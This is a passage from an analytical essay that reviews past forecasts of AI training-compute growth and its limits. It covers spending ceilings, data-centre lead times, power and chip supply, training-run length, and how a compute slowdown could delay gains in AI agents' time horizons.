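Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 900 times less than a training run on the trend would have used. With OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, the factor is about 700. At 2021 prices, a run on the trend would have cost $2.4 trillion.

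Carey's trend overshot just as badly. It implied that a training run would cost between $23 billion and $140 billion by March 2023, but training GPT-4 cost about $40 million.

The table compares each limit with a $1 billion run today.

| Forecast | Doubling time of compute | Limit for one run | When the trend would reach it | Doublings still to go in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | 3.5 months | $20 billion | 2022–2023 | 4.3 |
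| Carey, US government | 3.5 months | $200 billion | 2023–2024 | 7.6 |
| Lohn and Musser | 3.4 months | US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 | 15 |
| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla | 6 months | $200 billion, as in Carey | 2030, 2034 or 2040 | 7.6 |
| Heim | about 6 months | US GDP | mid-2030s | 15 |

Carey correctly predicted that compute would leave the 3.4-month doubling trend, as did Lohn and Musser, and it left well within the time they allowed. Brockman wrongly expected the trend to last five more years. By Meyer's account, Dario Amodei suggested in 2023 that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. He was also wrong. Grok 4 cost about a twentieth of that, though a frontier cluster may cost $10 billion by now.

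The forecasts based on six-month doublings are for dates that haven't arrived yet, but spending is roughly on course to match them. In the bearish scenario reconstructed from Carey's inputs, a training run costs about $580 million in July 2025, and Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million. Starting from $1 billion today, growth of 2.7-fold a year would bring the cost of a run to nearly $60 billion at the end of 2030, almost exactly the World Commerce Review figure. At the same growth rate, a run would cost more than US GDP in about 2037, a little later than Heim's date.

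When these forecasts missed, they were more often too low than too high. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected that the largest model of 2025 would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 took more than three times the top of that range, which is still too high for the forecast if the top is doubled to allow for the model's mid-year release. Bruegel thought AI hardware could cost the world more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. The industry already spends about that much each year, including buildings.

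### Whether compute slowed down or never grew that fast

According to the money argument, growth must slow before costs reach the ceiling, and growth did slow. This may support the argument, but the slowdown may have been smaller than it appeared if compute at the frontier was never really doubling every 3.4 months.

Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argues that growth in training compute had slowed sharply. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

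Even in hindsight it was hard to tell when the slowdown began. One reader pointed to an earlier estimate that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft, had used 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept it roughly on the trend. That estimate assumed each of 600 agents had trained for 14 days. Lyzhov thought the 14 days covered all of them together, and used a later paper on AlphaStar to estimate 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Another reader then said he had confused chips with boards and that the answer was 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, or a year and a half of growth on the trend.

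A few landmark runs show the slowdown, and also how much it depends on one system:

| Run | FLOP | Months since the previous run | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 61 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 | 1.0 | 32 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 28 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

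Without AlphaGo Zero, compute doubled every 4.8 months from AlexNet to GPT-3 and every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Excluding it removes both the period of 3.3-month doublings and the standstill that followed. Even Lohn and Musser's fast trend, extended back to October 2017, gives only about 35 petaFLOP/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used 1,860, about 50 times as many. Carey started his count from this outlier, which is one reason his trend was so far ahead of what happened.

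Larger datasets show slower growth for the early years too. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to mid-2020, doubling every 4.3 months. Among all notable models, it had grown 3.2-fold a year over the same period. OpenAI had picked well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time, and a small sample like that can easily overstate the growth rate.

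Some of the slowdown was real, though. A bent line fitted Epoch AI's frontier data better than a straight one in every resampling, with or without the AlphaGo systems. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) found the same using only models with at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. By one statistical criterion, there was a one in fifty million chance that a straight line was the better description. Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the bend doesn't seem to depend on one way of choosing models. The doubling time at the frontier most likely lengthened from a little over four months to a little under six.

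The ceiling can't explain even that smaller change. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million, which was 11 doublings below his limit for companies, and GPT-3 cost about as much or less. The need to build large clusters is a more likely cause. One of Lyzhov's readers relayed a suggestion that disruptions to chip supply were temporarily slowing growth.

Money may still have been a weaker limit. A training run that kept to the trend in 2021 could have cost a billion dollars, and AI companies had no product that would obviously pay for it. Another reader of Lyzhov's post argued that very large models would need a use that brought in revenue. If so, companies' own spending ceiling in 2021 was far below $20 billion, and it rose once people started paying for AI. Nobody can check this now, because no company is known to have considered such a run and turned it down.

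### Why the bounds held and the dates didn't

At more than tenfold growth a year, the upper bound on how long the trend could last hardly depends on the spending ceiling. A ceiling of all US GDP is 100 times higher than a ceiling of 1% of GDP, but spending would reach it only about two years later. Lohn and Musser could therefore rule out another decade of the trend without knowing how much anyone would actually pay. At the present growth in costs, the gap between the two dates would be almost five years.

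However, a bound on how long the trend can last is little help in predicting when it will end. Carey gave 2028 as the latest date, which is consistent with Lyzhov's account that the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI announced it. Every slowdown also pushes back the date when spending would reach the ceiling. In Lohn and Musser's middle case, the cost of a run would pass US GDP in November 2026. On current figures, it would do so in about 2037. The forecast has moved back almost eleven years in less than five, mainly because measured growth is slower. The US economy is only modestly larger than they assumed, so its size explains little of the delay.

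The forecasters also had trouble predicting what would happen after the trend broke. Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely much more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. But growth could be slower than elevenfold a year and still be very fast. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Lohn and Musser's trend would have reached that size in early 2025, so its end delayed such models by about five years but didn't rule them out.

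Lohn went further in 2023, writing that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending. One reason was that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 to 1,000. Returns were also diminishing. On one set of programming problems, he estimated that a $10 million model would succeed 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. And people who downloaded free models mostly chose small ones. His evidence was sensible, but his conclusion was wrong. The cost of the largest run has risen about 25-fold since GPT-4. If the gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have arrived in late 2028, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by late 2026. Lohn did allow that small improvements in performance might be worth a great deal to customers, which better describes what followed.

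*Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar but more careful forecast that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Stating this condition makes the forecast harder to misread.

Carey's ceiling for companies shows why that condition matters. He based the $20 billion on what Amazon and Google spent on all their research in 2017, treating that as roughly the most a company could spend. His limit still holds for a single run, since none has come close to $20 billion. But Anthropic, which didn't exist when he wrote, now spends on compute at a rate of nearly twice that amount a year, according to Epoch AI, using money from customers and investors.

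## How compute growth slows before and after spending stops rising

In the formula for years left, spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling. In practice, compute growth would probably slow earlier, because bigger projects take longer to build and training runs can't keep getting longer. Compute would also keep growing after spending reached the ceiling. With spending at a constant share of output, the compute that companies buy each year would still double about every 19 months. The compute used for frontier training runs now doubles about every six months.

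### The wait between a decision and a working model

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because of lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but hundreds of thousands may first require a new data centre, and a much larger order may require a new chip plant.

| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
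|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess from these figures is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Much of that comes from the last row, where building a new plant adds two and a half years in a single step. Between buying chips and upgrading a plant, the lead time rises by only about eight months per tenfold increase.

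Long lead times slow growth if investors wait to see what the last expansion earned before paying for the next one. Without that wait, a company that orders four times as much capacity every year also receives four times as much every year, only later. Epoch AI expects investors to wait, because a thousandfold expansion that failed would be ruinous, while a tenfold one would leave them the option of stopping. If a company takes each tenfold step only after the previous one has paid off, its capacity can grow 3.2-fold a year with a two-year wait, 2.2-fold with a three-year wait, and 1.6-fold with a five-year wait.

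Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A simple version of the rule delays it only to about 2033. This assumes that going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, with one extra year for the first step and two for the second. Epoch AI also says lead times might rise by only four months per step, which would make the delay less than a year.

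Since then, spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. Both companies have signed contracts that run for years, so they aren't waiting for each expansion to pay off, as the argument mainly assumes they would. The argument could still prove right later, since the largest sites and plants in the table have barely begun to open.

### Building times, power and chips in 2026

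Data centres have gone up quickly. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest take under two years to build from empty land. In its lead-time article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in June 2026 it projected that the site would hold a record amount of computing capacity by January 2028. These building times leave out part of the lead time, because Epoch AI starts counting when workers visibly clear the land, after the company has found a site and often a power supply.

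Compute at the largest single site may still grow unevenly. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre, was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects nothing meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, and then a return to trend when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids open. But Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100 equivalents would be about 30% below the fitted trend line, and growth from mid-2026 to January 2028 would be only 2.2-fold a year. Developers can avoid the limits of a single site by training one model at several, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

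Electric power at the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. A country's ability to supply this power depends a lot on its size. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts, the AI capacity Patel expects the world to add in 2026, would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The United States and China can meet such demand more easily, though within the US, companies still favour places such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer rules.

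Chip supply may be a harder limit. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory in one module, held back AI chip production in 2025, rather than processor dies. Chipmakers could therefore raise output without waiting for new processor plants. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter.

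That room is shrinking, because on Dwarkesh's forecast AI will have taken most of the advanced N3 capacity by the end of 2027. Further growth will then depend much more on new plants. A plant that takes four to five years wouldn't produce many chips before 2031 even if a company decided to build it today. The lead-time argument therefore looks more convincing for the years after 2027 than for 2026.

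### How long a training run can last

Longer runs have supplied part of the growth in training compute, and they have a limit of their own. A developer who wants the best model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* works out the best compromise. If a run of length *L* ends at a fixed deadline, and hardware and algorithms improve at a continuous yearly rate *g*, the useful compute is proportional to

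*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 and no progress in algorithms, the best length is 3.55 years. Better algorithms shorten it a great deal, because a run that starts early is stuck with old methods. Epoch AI later used hardware gains of 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic gains of threefold, so

*g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch AI expected them to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

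Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) instead assumes that training runs can last at most one year, and estimates that they will reach that limit in March 2029. The analysis gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030, but the page's summary gives a wider one, 2026 to 2036. Frontier training compute had grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. If every run had lasted a year, it would have grown only 3.2-fold a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

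Neither limit is firm. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* compared Epoch AI's model with past training runs, which fit all of its upper bounds except the shortest. The post rejects two of the model's assumptions but still estimates a maximum of roughly a year while hardware and algorithms improve at their recent pace. Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile, which would partly offset the slowdown. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the best run length would be about 17 months.

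Runs may also have been shorter in 2026 than the trend implies. To reach 8.6 months in May 2027, the longest runs would have to last about seven months now. According to Patel, Anthropic pre-trained Mythos for about two months, then did reinforcement learning, which took an unknown amount of time. If the whole run took four months, which is only a guess, and runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, they would reach 8.6 months in mid-2028 and a full year in mid-2029.

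### Growth at a constant share of output

Once spending stops rising as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as output, and each dollar still buys more compute. With the same hardware gain and output growth as before, compute purchases grow by

1.49 × 1.03 ≈ 1.53

times a year. That is 0.62 doublings a year, or one every 19 months, about a third of the recent pace of frontier training compute. If the hardware gain returned to 1.4-fold, closer to the longer-run estimates, a doubling would take 23 months.

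Chips might improve more slowly after spending stops rising, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. If AI chip sales stopped growing much, research budgets probably would too. The slowdown could take years to appear, because chips take a long time to develop and research from the boom years would still be leading to better chips.

Installed compute slows more gradually than purchases do. When the stock has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Suppose spending then goes completely flat, without even growing with output, while the hardware gain stays at 1.49. Taking the stock at that point as 1:

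| Years after spending goes flat | Compute added that year | Installed compute | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.0× |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0× |
| 2 | 1.48 | 3.47 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 2.21 | 5.68 | 1.6× |

The stock grows 5.7-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if it had kept tripling. These figures don't subtract retired chips, which make little difference at first because few chips are old. If every chip lasted exactly four years, annual growth would be 2.0-, 1.7- and 1.6-fold over the same three years and would settle at 1.49-fold in the fourth.

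A company's computing power keeps growing quickly for several years after the company can no longer raise its spending, and the company could use a larger share of that power for its largest training run.

### A second 2,000-fold increase

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In *Slowdown After 2028*, written in 2025, Vladimir Nesov expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of building a training system was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought was borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought was probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

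If the 2028 system gets built, training compute will have risen about 2,000-fold in six years. With spending flat after that and compute per dollar rising 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

so it would arrive around 2050. At the 1.53-fold growth calculated above, it would take about 18 years.

Nesov's schedule has been fairly accurate so far. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would have the equivalent of a million H100s by November, close to what he expected. The system he forecast for 2028 would need about 15 million. If the largest site has 3.7 million in January 2028 and then grows 3.3-fold a year, it will reach 15 million in early 2029. Companies could reach that total sooner by combining sites.

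Readers of the post wondered whether the slowdown would be so sharp. One split the growth in training compute into better chips, more chips and the use of a larger fraction of the world's chips in each run. That fraction has to stop rising eventually, but he guessed that chip production could still grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold together. At that rate, a second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

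He suggested that part of the gap between his figure and Nesov's came from profit margins, which should shrink once demand growth slows. Nesov replied by estimating how much this could help. He put the cost of a system of 100,000 H100s at about $49,000 per chip, including servers, networking and buildings. Even if 90% of the server price were profit and competition removed all of it, the system would cost 62% less. By his count, that saves 2.8 years out of 22.5. If the price drop came before 2029, it would speed up the boom and make the later slowdown look worse.

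I think Nesov is right about margins, but his comparison depends more on the assumption that spending stops rising. If spending grew 10% a year on top of his hardware gain, the second 2,000-fold increase would take under 18 years, still about three times as long as the first.

### What slower growth could do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower compute growth would delay more capable AI agents. They measure capability by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

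Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve in turn through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same steady rate, these assumptions lead to

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%, and λ/β is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, because the gains from training compute and from algorithmic efficiency both scale with compute growth. If spending stayed at a constant share of output, compute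 would double about 0.62 times a year instead of twice, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become nearly two years.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which imply that the company's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than on the old trend. These dates extend the 2019–2025 trend, so the gaps between them are more informative than the years. OpenAI has also signed large computing contracts since making the projections, so its compute growth may not slow as early as the forecast assumes.

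A harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown. Suppose that two years from now, growth falls to 31% of its old rate. A milestone that was three years away at the old rate would then have one year of progress left, which would take 3.2 years at the new rate, so it would arrive 2.2 years late. A milestone that was five years away would have three years of progress left and would arrive almost seven years late.

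To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, model families whose algorithms stay nearly the same while training compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If this effect is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

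This test supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it can't show whether algorithmic progress slows along with experimental compute, because the algorithms in each family don't change. The historical data can't settle that either, because compute, time horizons and the number of researchers all grew exponentially. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, provided OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves and speed up algorithmic progress without much extra compute.

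Another 2,000-fold increase in compute might also achieve less than the first. Nesov estimated that the ideal training data for a 2028 model with a common efficient design would be about 1,400 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The largest public crawl of the web had about 240 trillion before filtering. This shortage need not stop progress, because developers can repeat text several times with little loss and can use compute for reinforcement learning instead. But they couldn't rely on a new supply of human writing as they did in the first six years.

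### Progress on a fixed budget

The main reply to these forecasts is that much of AI progress has not depended on bigger budgets. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029 even if frontier compute slows, since chips will keep improving and companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the threefold yearly gain from algorithms to new training methods and better data. Combined with a 1.49-fold yearly gain from hardware, this would let a constant budget buy about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before.

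The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether algorithms would keep improving threefold a year (1.58 doublings) if compute for experiments stopped growing rapidly.

| | Doublings of compute a year | Doublings from algorithms | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 2.0 | 1.58 | 7 months |
| Constant share, algorithms keep their pace | 0.62 | 1.58 | 11 months |
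| Constant share, algorithms slow with compute | 0.62 | 0.49 | 23 months |

Progress slows by more than a third even in the middle row, so the reply reduces the expected slowdown but doesn't eliminate it. The algorithmic rate is also very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Over time, the truth could easily move from the middle row towards the bottom one. When researchers' compute stops growing quickly, they can use what they have more carefully, and they will have a backlog of ideas to test. One of Nesov's readers guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace. He expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.
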